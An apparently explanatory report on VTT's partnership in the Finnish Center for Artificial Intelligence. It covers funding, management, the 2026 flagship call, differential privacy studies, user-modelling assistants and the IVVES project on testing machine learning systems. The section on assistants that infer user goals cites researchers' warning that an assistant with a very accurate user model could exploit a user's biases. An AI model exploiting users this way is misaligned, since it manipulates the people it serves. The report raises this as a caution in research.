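# VTT Technical Research Centre of Finland as a partner in the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence

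## How FCAI is set up and what VTT's place in it is

Aalto University, the University of Helsinki and VTT Technical Research Centre of Finland Ltd jointly run the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), a research centre and network that began work at the start of 2018. FCAI has been a national flagship since January 2019. Under this status, the Research Council of Finland, the state research funding agency (formerly the Academy of Finland in English), gives it a long-term grant and expects strong science and benefits for the economy and society in return. The grant ends on 31 December 2026. The Academy of Finland (2023) put the number of FCAI researchers at 200, and the Research Council of Finland's *FCAI* page summarises their research as work on data efficiency, understandability, and trust and ethics.

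Two of the partners are universities, and VTT is a company. A company's role in such a research centre is less obvious than a university's, and most accounts of VTT's role come from the partners themselves, who had reason to present the arrangement favourably.

### A company among universities

The Finnish state owns all of VTT and oversees it through the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment. VTT was founded in 1942 and has been a non-profit limited company since January 2015. At the end of 2025 it had 2,349 employees, including 1,487 research staff. It does applied research on practical problems that companies and public bodies want solved. Roughly 70% of its income comes from commissioned work and competitive research grants. The state provides the rest so that VTT can carry out its statutory research task, and VTT keeps the two kinds of funding separate.

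The University of Helsinki is a self-governing public corporation and Aalto belongs to a foundation, but both get most of their core funding from the Ministry of Education and Culture, and that funding is their largest source of income. The law requires them to teach and award degrees as well as do research, while VTT does neither teaching nor degrees. These differences affect what each side wants from a shared project. A new learning method that other researchers admire and cite is a good result for a university department even if nobody ever pays to use it, whereas VTT needs customers. The difference is not sharp, since VTT published 598 scientific articles in 2024 and both universities work with companies.

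### VTT's entry in June 2018

The two universities launched FCAI without VTT. On 15 June 2018, some months after the launch, FCAI announced that VTT would join as a "third founding member". By January 2019 FCAI was naming all three organisations as its founders, and someone reading only the later material would not learn that the universities came first.

According to the 2018 announcement, FCAI wanted VTT for its strong industry networks and know-how in applied technology, which were to help put the universities' research to use in companies, public organisations and society at large. FCAI also expected VTT to speed up the renewal of Finnish industry. Aalto University's *Finnish Center of Artificial Intelligence FCAI and VTT join forces* has nearly the same wording, so the two texts amount to one statement. Tua Huomo, an executive vice president, speaks for VTT in both, and the quoted remarks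 cover what AI would do for growth, working life and medical care but not what VTT itself would contribute.

Two years later, VTT said that its work in FCAI centres on how people put the results of AI research to practical use, and that this requires concrete action such as joint research projects with industry. When it later joined ELLIS Institute Finland, an institute for basic AI research, VTT described its role similarly, saying that the universities produce new knowledge and VTT turns it into applications. The partners therefore agree about the division of labour. None of these statements presents VTT as a source of new AI methods for FCAI, although VTT had several AI research teams by the 1980s.

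VTT may also have joined in June 2018 because the flagship call that FCAI went on to win opened that month. According to the Academy of Finland, one international panel reviewed the shortlisted applications for scientific quality and another reviewed them for the impact of the research. A partner with customers across Finnish industry would have been useful before the second panel. But this connection is a guess, since neither FCAI's announcement nor Aalto's mentions the call.

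### The flagship grant and the €250 million budget

Unlike an ordinary research grant, a flagship grant goes to organisations that commit to building up a whole cluster of research and cooperation. The Research Council expects them to add substantial money of their own. The 2018 call drew 15 applications, and nine reached the second stage. On 8 January 2019 the Research Council selected four, including FCAI, bringing the total number of flagships to six.

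VTT co-hosted three of the six flagships. Besides FCAI, these were a flagship for photonics (the technology of light) and FinnCERES, which works on materials from biomass. Aalto co-hosted the latter two as well. FCAI was therefore one of several similar arrangements between VTT and a university it already knew well.

The first grant was €8.3 million for four years from January 2019, according to the University of Helsinki's *Significant boost for AI research from the Academy of Finland*, which also gives FCAI's total budget as about €250 million over eight years. For the second term, which runs to the end of 2026, FCAI reported that the Research Council had reserved up to just over €11 million. The Council confirmed half of that in 2022 and was to grant the other half in early 2025.

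The Research Council's funding over the two terms adds up to at most about €19.3 million, or about 8% of the €250 million budget. FCAI itself called the Council's money "only a fraction" of the budget.

The other €231 million or so had to come from elsewhere, mainly the host organisations. The only published figure for the hosts' contribution covers all six flagships together: the Academy of Finland (2019) expected their hosts to put in €320 million between 2019 and 2022, alongside €54.5 million of its own. That is a ratio of nearly six to one, compared with about twelve to one in FCAI's budget. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and FCAI's €231 million also includes money from outside the host organisations. For example, two private foundations, the Technology Industries of Finland Centennial Foundation and the Jane and Aatos Erkko Foundation, gave FCAI €1 million, according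 to Aalto University's *Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence and research groups from Aalto received €1.4M*.

It is hard to tell how much of the €250 million was new money, because FCAI and the University of Helsinki announced the figure without a breakdown. A budget of that size for some 200 researchers could well include salaries and project grants that the hosts would have had anyway. If so, the flagship grant paid for the joint activities on top of those. The figure is also what the partners planned to spend, not what they spent. FCAI published it in January 2019, when the first term had just begun, and repeated it unchanged in 2022.

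The *Granted funding* register on Research.fi, a national information service on Finnish research, lists three separate FCAI grants starting in 2025, one each for VTT, Aalto and the University of Helsinki. The start year fits the second half of the second-term funding. The entries show that VTT receives flagship funding directly from the Research Council, not as a subcontractor of Aalto. They do not include amounts, and VTT's share of the funding is not available. It is also unclear how much VTT added from its own funds.

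There is also no standard split from which to estimate VTT's share. The University of Turku's *Turun yliopistoon merkittävä lippulaivarahoitus Suomen Akatemialta* gives the university's share of the November 2026 grants to two flagships it leads: €8.24 million of a little over €11 million (about three quarters) and €3.87 million of about €7.8 million (about half). Because the division varies this much, dividing FCAI's funding by three would only be a guess.

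### VTT's seats in the management

FCAI's director is Samuel Kaski, a professor at Aalto, and at the start of the flagship term its vice-director was Petri Myllymäki, a professor at the University of Helsinki. Huomo of VTT was in charge of the network for industry and society. An early FCAI page for companies lists Kaski as responsible for fundamental AI research, Myllymäki for the use of AI across other fields, and Huomo for applied research and proof of concept services, which are small trials of whether a method works on a company's real problem.

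In May 2020 VTT gave overall responsibility for its FCAI work to Heikki Ailisto, a research professor who had coordinated the company's AI research and surveyed Finland's AI expertise for the Prime Minister's Office. Ailisto also joined FCAI's steering group, according to VTT and to FCAI's *Real AI for real impact on industry and society*, which gives VTT at least one seat. The universities also have seats. HIIT's *Sustainability to receive increased attention at FCAI* reports that Laura Ruotsalainen, an associate professor at the University of Helsinki, was appointed to the group to advance research that supports sustainable development. It is not clear from these sources how many members the group has or how it reaches decisions when the partners disagree.

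VTT also supplies some of FCAI's day-to-day staff. FCAI's *Steering group* page, which covers the administration as well, lists a VTT employee as coordinator of the Industry and Society programme and someone at Aalto as the main press contact.

VTT's most prominent post has been on an outside body, the Impact Advisory Board, which FCAI set up in April 2019 with Antti Vasara, then VTT's chief executive, as chair. FCAI's *Prestigious board of advisors to support the impact of the Finnish Center* lists the other members, including a venture capitalist, a director general from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, which oversees VTT, and Risto Siilasmaa, who chaired the boards of Nokia and the security company F-Secure. The board's job was to offer new viewpoints on the research agenda and to advise on how FCAI could have more effect on business and society. It could only advise, so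 chairing it gave VTT visibility and a chance to be heard more than control. Vasara left as VTT's chief executive in August 2025.

The appointments closely follow the 2018 agreement, with people from the universities directing the research and people from VTT responsible for getting it to companies. VTT could take part in wider decisions through the steering group, but none of the posts described here put it in charge of a line of basic research.

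### What changes on 1 January 2027

FCAI's eight years as a flagship end with its second term on 31 December 2026, when the Research Council's grant stops. The three partners could keep the network running with other money, which was always meant to cover more than nine tenths of the budget, but any further flagship funding had to come through a new competition.

The Research Council held that competition in the spring of 2026. Under the Research Council of Finland's *2026 Finnish Flagship Programme 5*, universities and government research institutes could apply, alone or as a consortium. The Council pays up to 70% of a project's total costs and the host organisations pay the rest. Funding runs from 1 January 2027 to 30 April 2031 and, if an interim evaluation goes well, from 1 January 2031 to the end of 2034. The Council set aside €60 million for the first period and planned another €60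 million for the second, subject to Parliament's approval.

The 70% ceiling and the 8% that FCAI received probably measure different things. The ceiling applies to the costs in each applicant's project budget, and only costs that pass through the host's own books count towards it. FCAI's 8% is a share of everything the partners planned to spend under its name.

The terms also prohibit recipients from using the grant for economic activity, which affects an organisation like VTT more than a university. VTT sells research to customers, so as a member of a new flagship it would have to keep paid commissions outside the grant, even where they used the flagship's results.

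The Research Council of Finland received 36 applications to its fifth Flagship call by the deadline of 25 March (Research Council of Finland, *36 applications submitted to fifth Finnish Flagship call*, 2026). It announced on 19 November 2026 that it had chosen six. Their topics are inequality and interventions, global health threats, AI expertise, the study of emotions, a just transition to hydrogen, and combined intelligence and data networks (Research Council of Finland, *Suomen Akatemia valitsi kuusi uutta lippulaivaa*, 2026).

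Aalto University announced in *Aalto koordinoi tekoälyn tutkimuksen lippulaivaa ja on mukana neljässä muussa hankkeessa* (2026) that it coordinates FCAI-X, the flagship for AI expertise, which is to develop new AI methods. The University of Turku announced on the same day that it is a partner in the flagship. Turku was not one of FCAI's three hosts, so the new consortium is not the same as the old one.

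VTT's membership of FCAI-X is unconfirmed. The shared name is not evidence either way, because the Research Council judged FCAI-X as a new application with its own list of members. There are two reasons to think VTT's membership plausible, though they fall well short of showing it. The flagship on inequality, which the Research Council first selected on the same day as FCAI, returns in 2027 as INVEST Forward!, with both of its original hosts and two new members. VTT's industry links would also have suited the call, in which reviewers again looked closely at economic impact and the role of collaborators. The call's terms barred any change to a consortium after the deadline, so if VTT is a funded member from January, it was already in the application in March 2026.

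## Research on trustworthy and human-centred AI

VTT is responsible for bringing FCAI's research to companies. The research has three objectives, one for each main weakness that FCAI sees in existing AI. FCAI explains them on an early page about its plans. Data efficiency means learning from little data. This matters because the most successful systems need large, carefully labelled datasets that many fields cannot supply or afford. Trust and ethics covers security, privacy, fairness and reliable results. Understandability means that people should be able to see how a system arrives at an output and how uncertain that output is, and that the system should model its user well enough to help. Trust and ethics roughly corresponds to trustworthy AI, and the part of understandability that concerns the user is human-centred AI.

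### The seven research programmes

FCAI divides the work among seven programmes. Each has a coordinating professor and serves at least two of the objectives. The table follows the list on FCAI's current research page.

| Programme | Problem it addresses | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Agile probabilistic AI | Models that express their own uncertainty are slow to build and check | Aki Vehtari, Aalto University |
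| R2 Simulator-based inference | AI needs reasoning that is efficient and that people can interpret | Jukka Corander, University of Helsinki |
| R3 Next-generation data-efficient deep learning | Deep learning needs a lot of data and human labelling | Arno Solin, Aalto University |
| R4 Privacy-preserving and secure AI | Trained models can leak personal data, and attackers can exploit them | Antti Honkela, University of Helsinki |
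| R5 Interactive AI | AI has a poor grasp of its users' goals and abilities | Antti Oulasvirta, Aalto University |
| R6 Autonomous AI | Machines that act on their own have to stay safe over long periods | Ville Kyrki, Aalto University |
| R7 AI in society | It is unclear what makes AI socially acceptable and what its use leads to | Petri Ylikoski, University of Helsinki |

Aalto supplies four of the research programme coordinators, the University of Helsinki three and VTT none. VTT's only coordinating post on the page is in the Highlight programmes, which apply the basic research to particular fields. Mikko Mäkelä, a research professor at VTT, runs the one on AI-driven design of materials with Milica Todorovic of the University of Turku. Patrick Rinke of Aalto was the coordinator on the early page, so VTT took on this role later. When that page was written, FCAI was also considering a research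 programme on industrial AI, which would have suited VTT well, but no such programme is among the seven.

About 70 professors take part with their groups, so coordinators are only a small part of the staff. FCAI's *Research Program 4 (R4)* also lists the privacy programme's eleven group leaders, six from Helsinki and five from Aalto. VTT researchers may work with one of these groups, but none leads a group in this programme, which is the closest to trustworthy AI.

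### Differential privacy and a copy of Finland's diabetes data

The privacy programme relies mainly on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Deleting names does not set such a limit, because the other details in a record may still identify someone.

Suppose two datasets, x and y, are identical except for one person's record. A method M, which has some randomness built in, analyses one of them and produces an output. Ligett (2016), in *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response*, calls M ε-differentially private if the following holds for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

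Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S]

One person's record can make any given result at most e^ε times as likely, so a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and about 55 at ε = 4.

An old survey technique shows how this works. An interviewer wants to know how many people have done something embarrassing, and asks each of them to flip a coin out of sight. Those who get tails answer truthfully, while those who get heads flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. A person who has done it therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and a person who has not says "yes" only after two heads, with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and it is also 3 for the answer "no", so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

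A "yes" is then some evidence that a person has done it, but anyone can say the coin decided their answer. The interviewer can still estimate the overall share. If a share p of the population has done it, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 40% "yes" answers point to a true share of about 30%.

Under differential privacy, each new analysis of the same data weakens the privacy guarantee, because the ε values add up. But once a private result is released, people can process it in any way without weakening the guarantee further.

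*Privacy-preserving data sharing via probabilistic modeling* (Jälkö, Lagerspetz and colleagues, 2021), which FCAI lists as an example of its privacy programme's publications, describes a way to share sensitive data. The data holder trains a statistical model on the dataset once, under differential privacy, and then uses the model to generate records of artificial people. Other researchers can analyse these records as often as they like without further loss of privacy.

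The team tried this on Finnish register data covering 226,372 men and 208,148 women. An earlier study of the data had found that people with diabetes were more likely to die of alcohol-related causes. Jälkö and colleagues generated artificial copies and ran the same analysis on them, 100 times for each level of privacy. They counted the finding as reproduced only if the link was statistically significant for all three types of diabetes treatment.

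For men, the copies reproduced the finding with high probability at ε = 1, a level the researchers consider in line with accepted standards. For women, they had to loosen the privacy guarantee to ε = 4, probably because the data contained only 520 alcohol-related deaths among women, compared with 2,312 among men, and the noise that protects individuals also obscures rare patterns. The pattern among women was fairly weak even in the original data. When the team drew new samples from that data, about 30% also failed the test.

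An artificial copy can also reproduce a finding but get its size wrong. For women who used only insulin, the original regression coefficient was 1.68, which corresponds to a death rate about five times as high as for women without diabetes. The copies at ε = 1 gave 0.91 on average, or about two and a half times as high. For men, the corresponding coefficients were much closer, at 1.21 and 1.03. Jälkö and colleagues could see the gap by comparing the copies with the real data, which someone with only an artificial copy could not do.

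Results improved when the model included expert knowledge, such as the fact that men and women differ in alcohol-related deaths and that a person alive at the end of a study has no cause of death. For men at ε = 1, this raised the success rate by almost 40%. Such knowledge does not weaken privacy, because it does not come from the sensitive data, and it leaves the model with less to learn. Including it therefore serves the objectives of both trust and data efficiency.

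### What later privacy research added

Differential privacy takes extra effort, so developers may wonder whether they could train on more data instead. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) tested this on image classifiers in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*. They took existing models trained on general images and adapted them to new, smaller datasets without any privacy protection. They then tried to tell whether a particular image had been in the training data by training 256 imitation models, some with the image and some without it, and checking which group the adapted model resembled.

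In theory, and roughly in the experiments, the attacker's average advantage over guessing falls with the square root of the number of examples per class, so four times as many examples cut it in half. For the most exposed images, four times as many examples removed only about 30% of the advantage.

Tobaben and colleagues then estimated how many examples per class a two-class system would need before the attack did no better than differential privacy with ε = 1 would allow. If the attacker wrongly identifies 10% of the images outside the training data as part of it, the system would need 160 examples per class on average and about 7 million for the most exposed images. The larger number is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, so its exact value means little, but few hospitals could collect anywhere near that many images.

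FCAI helped to fund the study. In FCAI's *How can we ensure anonymity of AI systems?* (2025), Honkela draws on the study to recommend that developers use techniques such as differential privacy, pointing out that Finnish law and the new European Health Data Space Act require AI systems developed with health data to be anonymous.

The usual private training method limits the influence of each example and adds noise at every step, and the large amount of computing this takes has been an obstacle. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues in Honkela's group and at the chip company Nvidia measured the slowdown in *Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (2024). Ordinary training processed 2.6 to 8 times as many examples per second as a simple version of private training with Opacus, a standard software library, but only about 1.2 times as many as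 their own version. Their version ran on different software from the ordinary training they compared it with, so some of the improvement may come from the software. The work won a best paper award at a conference on trustworthy machine learning in March 2026, according to FCAI's *Faster AI systems that are also privacy-preserving*. The group plans to work on large language models next.

Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy. The American standards agency NIST calls it relatively mature but says a lack of standards makes it harder to adopt, because customers can't easily judge the privacy guarantees that software vendors make.

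### Systems that infer what a user wants

The Interactive AI programme addresses the problem that people often cannot say exactly what they want from a system. According to FCAI's *Interactive AI*, it develops ways to infer people's beliefs and goals from what they do, and to predict how the system's actions will affect them.

The usual method starts with a set of possible goals and a probability for each. A user model gives the probability that a person with a given goal would make a given choice. Researchers commonly assume that people favour better options without always picking the best one, so they make the probability of a choice proportional to e^(β × value), where the value is how well the option serves the goal. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very high β they nearly always pick the best option. The system updates the goal probabilities after every choice.

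If goals A and B start out equally probable and the user does something that has an 80% chance under A and a 20% chance under B, the probability of goal A rises to 80%. A second choice of the same kind raises it to 94%. The system offers whatever help looks best given these probabilities, then uses the user's reaction to update them.

The FCAI-funded study *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018) applied this to word search. The system shows one word at a time and asks whether it is relevant to a target word that only the user knows. Most systems take the answers at face value, but people may answer strategically. FCAI's *Designing AI that understands humans’ goals better* (2019) gives the example of someone who is looking for "football" and has seen only food words. When the first sports word appears, that person will probably say "yes" to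 steer the search towards sport.

The researchers therefore gave the system a model of a user who is trying to teach it. In simulations, this greatly improved the search when the user answered strategically but made it markedly worse when the user did not. They solved the problem by combining the two user models and inferring from the answers which one fitted.

Ten university students and researchers then tried the combined version and a version that took answers at face value, with 20 target words. The combined version found relevant words faster, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01) after 12 questions. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small, and the participants knew exactly which word they wanted, which people who need help often don't. Samuel Kaski, FCAI's director and one of the study's researchers, said in 2019 that such systems could understand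 users' goals "only in very simple situations".

De Peuter and Kaski (2022) moved on to longer tasks in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, again with FCAI funding. Their assistant infers the user's goal and way of thinking, and gives advice instead of taking over. If it infers the wrong goal, the user can ignore the advice, so little harm is done.

In one task, a simulated user planned a day trip from 100 possible sights. About half of the users would not consider adding a sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Over 75 runs, users who had made 18 or more decisions had better trips with the advising assistant than with any of the automated alternatives. In the other task, the user managed stock for three products over 50 periods while consistently over- or underestimating demand. The average score over 20 runs was 185.5 with advice and 123.7 with no assistance.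 A system that first observed the user and then took over scored 165.6. A system that was given the user's true goal from the start scored slightly higher than advice, at 187.6.

These experiments used simulated users, not real people. The simulated users behaved according to the same general model that the assistant used to interpret them, which strongly favoured the assistant. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they did not test what happens when that model is wrong, and that a perfect model of a human is unlikely. They also warn that an assistant with a very accurate model could exploit a user's biases.

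User models are attractive because they reduce the need for data. An online shop can learn from millions of customers, but an architect's next house is a one-off. In HIIT's *Next-gen AI designers won't crush human creativity*, De Peuter says that a user model based on cognitive science "takes the place of big data" in this research.

Deciding when to help is still difficult. *MindZero* (2026), which does not appear to be FCAI work, includes a task in which a helper must guess at every step which two blocks a simulated person wants to put together. According to the paper, a helper that waits too long is of little use, and one that commits too early may work towards the wrong goal and waste more time than it saves.

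### VTT's own AI professors and heart project

The FCAI studies above came from Aalto, the University of Helsinki and partners outside FCAI such as Nvidia and Kyoto University. VTT has worked on similar themes, but under its own name.

VTT's October 2025 press release *3 misconceptions about artificial intelligence* introduced Arash Hajikhani and Samuel Marchal as the company's new AI professors and presented their opinions, not research results. Hajikhani, whose field is AI and large language models, thinks the value of AI depends on what people use it for, how clearly they instruct it and whether it was trained on the right data. Hajikhani believes many companies have rushed to put chatbots on their websites and found them inadequate. Hajikhani also thinks that systems handling critical information should be transparent and that people should be able to intervene in them, which is close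 to FCAI's position on trust.

Marchal, who works on cybersecurity in the age of AI, considers AI useful for detecting scams and malware and for processing large amounts of data, but not as a replacement for security experts. Marchal says researchers in the field often get more out of older machine learning methods, because language models make too many errors for work in which one mistake can do serious damage. Language models have improved considerably since October 2025, so this criticism may already be out of date.

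VTT's release does not mention FCAI. Marchal worked at Aalto from 2015 to 2024, which covers much of FCAI's existence, but many people at Aalto have no connection to FCAI. Without better evidence, this report treats the two professorships as VTT's own.

According to VTT's *Making better use of health data*, developers struggle to use health data for tasks such as predicting who is at risk of heart disease, because the data sits in separate systems under strict laws. VTT and its partners worked on this problem in Secur-e-Health, a five-country project in the European research programme ITEA. The project ran from January 2023 to December 2025, according to VTT's *Secur-e-Health* record. The company Kelvin Zero led it, and VTT coordinated the Finnish partners, which included the technology companies Bittium and Solita.

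*A privacy-preserving solution for using AI in cardiovascular care*, whose results VTT presented in June 2026, describes a design for both prevention and treatment. For prevention, the researchers tested federated learning, in which each organisation trains a model on its own patients' data and shares what the model has learned but not the patient records. For people already in treatment, they built a process for obtaining consent, collecting heart monitoring data and combining it with other records for the doctor.

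VTT reports that models from federated learning "can perform as well as" models from conventional training, but the release gives no figures, so it is unclear how often they did or on how many patients. Federated learning keeps the records where they are, but the finished model may still reveal who was in the training data, as the image classifiers did in Honkela's group. VTT does not say whether the project used differential privacy to prevent this.

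VTT does not mention FCAI in its account of the project, although FCAI's strong expertise in differential privacy and its special interest group on federated learning were clearly relevant. The Finnish funding came from Business Finland, the state agency for innovation funding.

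## The IVVES project on testing machine learning systems

VTT and the University of Helsinki took part in IVVES (Industrial-grade Verification and Validation of Evolving Systems), a European project on testing machine learning systems. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. An evolving system changes quickly, because its developers keep updating it or because it learns while in use. The topic fits FCAI's trust objective. IVVES belonged to the ITEA programme, as did the heart project Secur-e-Health. Its partners published reports that show in some detail who did what.

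### Partners, funding and division of work

Philips led IVVES, which ran from October 2019 to December 2022. A leaflet on the results, ITEA's *Industrial-grade verification and validation of evolving systems*, lists 24 partners in Finland, the Netherlands, Sweden, Spain and Canada. The project page, ITEA's *Industrial-grade Verification and Validation of Evolving Systems*, lists six companies in Finland: Futurice, HeadAI, Solita, Techila Technologies, Philips and the security company WithSecure, which was called F-Secure for most of the project.

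FCAI's *Three-year project on testing of machine learning systems launched*, from early 2020, reports Business Finland support of €1.4 million for VTT and €1.3 million for the University of Helsinki. However, the university's record of the project, *Industrial-grade Verification and Validation of Evolving Systems*, lists a grant of €920,619, about 70% of the announced sum. Perhaps €1.3 million was the university's whole budget and the grant covered only part of it. If so, VTT's €1.4 million may also be a budget, but it is unclear how much VTT received.

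Johan Plomp of VTT coordinated the Finnish partners and, with research professor Mark van Gils, led VTT's work. Professors Tommi Mikkonen and Jukka K. Nurminen led the work at the university. VTT concentrated on machine learning models and their data, and its researchers are listed first on the project's opening survey of that field, by Sourkatti, Merilinna and colleagues (2020). *Validation methods and techniques* (Nguena-Timo, Petrenko and colleagues, 2020), a report on testing evolving systems more broadly, has authors from the university and F-Secure but none from VTT.

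The two FCAI partners seem to have worked in parallel more than jointly. The project's final report on machine learning, *Final version of Validation Methods and Techniques for ML* by Nikolic, Pillay and colleagues (2022), credits VTT alone with its two main contributions. The university had closer ties to F-Secure, whose staff wrote several papers with Nurminen and Mikkonen.

### Why testing before release is not enough

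An ordinary program follows rules that people wrote, so a tester can work out the correct output for an input and compare it with the program's output. Developers use machine learning when they cannot write the rules, for example because nobody can define a tumour pixel by pixel, so they have no full specification to test against. The model's behaviour also depends on its training data, and retraining can make correct answers wrong even if the code stays the same.

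Testers call the lack of a known correct answer the oracle problem. In *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems* (2021), Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse when a system must adapt to its surroundings over a long period. The range of possible situations also makes testing difficult. They cite an estimate that a self-driving car would need 275 million test miles to show statistically that it causes fewer fatal accidents than human drivers.

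A test result can go out of date when a model's inputs change. Suppose a factory uses a model to spot faulty parts in photographs. The model is right about 98% of daylight photos and 70% of photos taken under lamps. Daylight photos make up 95% of the developers' test set, so its test accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%. The factory then starts a night shift, and half the photos are now taken under lamps. Accuracy falls to 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 70% = 84%, and the share of wrong answers rises from 3.4% to 16%.

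Only the mix of inputs has changed in this example, while the model and the definition of a faulty part have stayed the same. Researchers call this covariate shift. In concept drift, the correct answers change. For instance, if a customer starts rejecting scratched parts, the model will approve parts that it should reject, even in daylight. The factory may not notice either problem until someone inspects the parts by hand. Aho, Vos and colleagues therefore argue in *IVVES (Industrial-Grade Verification and Validation of Evolving Systems)* that testing during development is no longer enough for systems that adapt in use.

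### VTT's artificial brain scans

VTT reported its results in project documents. The publication list by Plomp and van Helvoort (2022), in *Dissemination & standardisation report*, includes no papers by VTT researchers but more than ten entries from the university's group.

One of VTT's two contributions was for Philips, which needs many brain scans to check its magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners and their software. Volunteers are scarce and mostly healthy, and privacy rules limit the use of hospital data. VTT tried to generate artificial scans with existing generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another classifies images as real or generated.

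The artificial scans were far worse than the originals when the training data came from fewer than 400 brain tumour patients. They were much better with data from 1,112 healthy young adults, and a medical expert confirmed that the anatomy looked correct. This solved only part of the problem, because Philips lacked scans that showed disease and could already scan healthy volunteers, though slowly. By March 2022, VTT had first results from 366 Alzheimer's patients. It warned that the abdomen might need much more data than the brain, which is a fairly easy case because it varies little between people.

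VTT checked that the artificial scans of healthy adults were not copies of real ones, but acknowledged that it is very hard to prove such a model fully preserves privacy. The check is much weaker than differential privacy, because an artificial scan can reveal something about a person without being a copy.

### VTT's checks on data, models and predictions

VTT also contributed tools for finding bad training data, avoiding needlessly complex models and warning about unreliable predictions. To find bad training data, VTT used Data Shapley, a method from other researchers that estimates how much each example helps the model.

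A simpler way to value a training example is to remove it, retrain the model and see whether the model gets worse, but this undervalues duplicates. Suppose a training set has only two identical examples, and the model scores 50% with neither and 60% with one or both. Removing either one doesn't change the score, so each looks worthless. Data Shapley adds the examples in every possible order and averages the improvement from each one. Whichever example comes first adds 10 points and the other adds none, so each gets a value of 5 points.

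Larger datasets have too many possible orders to try, so VTT used a faster version in its experiments. This version relies on a simple model that classifies each new case by the most similar known cases. VTT took a public dataset of 569 breast cancer cases, used half for training and reversed a quarter of the labels in that half. Most of the reversed examples got negative values. As VTT removed the lowest-valued examples, performance on separate test data improved until about 30% were gone.

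VTT also added random noise to a quarter of the training values in a set of 20,640 Californian housing records. There, the improvement stopped after about 10%, and much of the noise was too small to matter. Both tests used random errors. Systematic errors, such as a clinic always mislabelling the same condition, would probably be harder to find because the wrong examples would be consistent with one another.

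VTT tried choosing a model's complexity with mutation validation, which alters some training labels and needs no separate test data. On the breast cancer data, this method favoured decision trees with about 10 leaves (end points), while cross-validation, the standard method, gave its best stable score at 18 leaves. VTT concluded that the larger trees were unnecessarily complex, but the smaller ones may have been somewhat less accurate.

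VTT's warning tool addresses a weakness of models made of many decision trees. Each tree sorts every new case, however unusual, into one of its existing leaves, so the model can keep giving the same confident answer far outside its training data. VTT gave each leaf a small extra model that learns what the leaf's training cases looked like. This extra model uses only the features that led to that leaf, so it ignores differences that do not affect the prediction. A model with 100 trees of 18 leaves each would need 1,800 of these extra models, which takes a lot of computing.

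In one test, VTT trained a tree-based model on a noisy wave with 20% of the data removed from the middle and 20% from the end. Disagreement among the trees, a common measure of uncertainty, was high in the middle gap but misleadingly low at the end, whereas VTT's tool flagged both gaps. VTT called its test cases "synthetic and very trivial", so the method still needed a trial on a real system.

### Monitoring and fault tolerance at F-Secure and the university

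F-Secure went further and put a monitoring system into use. The company's model classifies computers by their behaviour, such as which programs they start and which files they open. Correct answers for new cases often arrive late or not at all, so F-Secure tracks the model's uncertainty, measured by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives each class. With three classes, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of about 0.11, while 40%, 35% and 25% give about 1.08.

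F-Secure tested this on data with known answers, using models from March, June and September 2021. Around the turn of the year, all three became less accurate, and their average uncertainty peaked at the same time. The company could then retrain a model or correct suspicious labels. The evidence comes from only one system over about a year. VTT's experiments also suggest that the method can miss a drop in accuracy when a model is confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs, because entropy stays low. VTT's tool could catch some of these cases.

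When Myllyaho and colleagues in the university's group reviewed the research literature, they found few papers that described such monitoring. They searched four databases between November 2019 and March 2020 and narrowed 1,164 papers to 90 about practical AI systems. Researchers had validated these systems through trials, simulations, model-centred tests and expert opinion. The checks described for use after deployment included failure monitors, backup safety channels, voting between components and limits on inputs or outputs.

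The university also tested how sensor faults affect three tools, from Microsoft, Intel and Facebook, that build forecasting models largely automatically. It ran them on temperature and taxi data with missing, abnormal or stuck readings. Some tools performed well with one kind of fault and badly with another, and the group found it hard to predict which would do well, so a company would have to test them on the faults it expects.

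In a later paper, *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*, Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022) investigate whether a neural network is more likely to be wrong when two nodes that rarely activate together both activate. Plomp and van Helvoort list this paper, the literature review and another paper on fault tolerance among the results of IVVES.

### What companies used and what the project could not show

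ITEA reports that the project beat all four of these targets:

| Measure | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Fault detection and prediction | 30% better | 50% better |
| Data and information quality | 40% better | about 70% better |
| Test speed | 20% faster | over 30% faster |
| Test coverage | 90% greater | over 120% greater |

The leaflet does not explain what the partners compared these results with, which tools produced them or how they measured data quality. The percentages are therefore of little use for judging any single method, and they cannot be used to judge VTT's methods.

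Reports of specific uses are more informative. Besides F-Secure's monitoring system, *Initial IVVES Methodology for V&V of ES* (Leandro, Caubilla et al., 2021) describes a company tool, already used by an open-source project, that finds software tests with erratic results. The Dutch bank ING tried a partner's automatic testing tool on its mobile banking app. According to ITEA, the partners had also applied the project's decision support for maintenance to existing trains.

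The link to VTT is weaker. ITEA lists the artificial brain scans among the results in use but does not name a product that depends on them. In March 2022, VTT was still working out how to feed the scans into a test system. ITEA also notes that Philips's SmartSpeed MRI software received clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, but does not explain what IVVES contributed to it. This evidence is far from enough to prove ITEA's broader claim that companies can now validate products with machine learning and release them in regulated markets.

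Outsiders may also have found the tools hard to adopt. In the project's guide to its methods, *Final IVVES Methodology for V&V of ES* by Boylan, Leandro and colleagues (2022), many entries still had the template's questions instead of the technical requirements and licence. The partners planned to put the latest details online. IVVES won an ITEA Award of Excellence for innovation in 2023, but the award came from the programme it belonged to.

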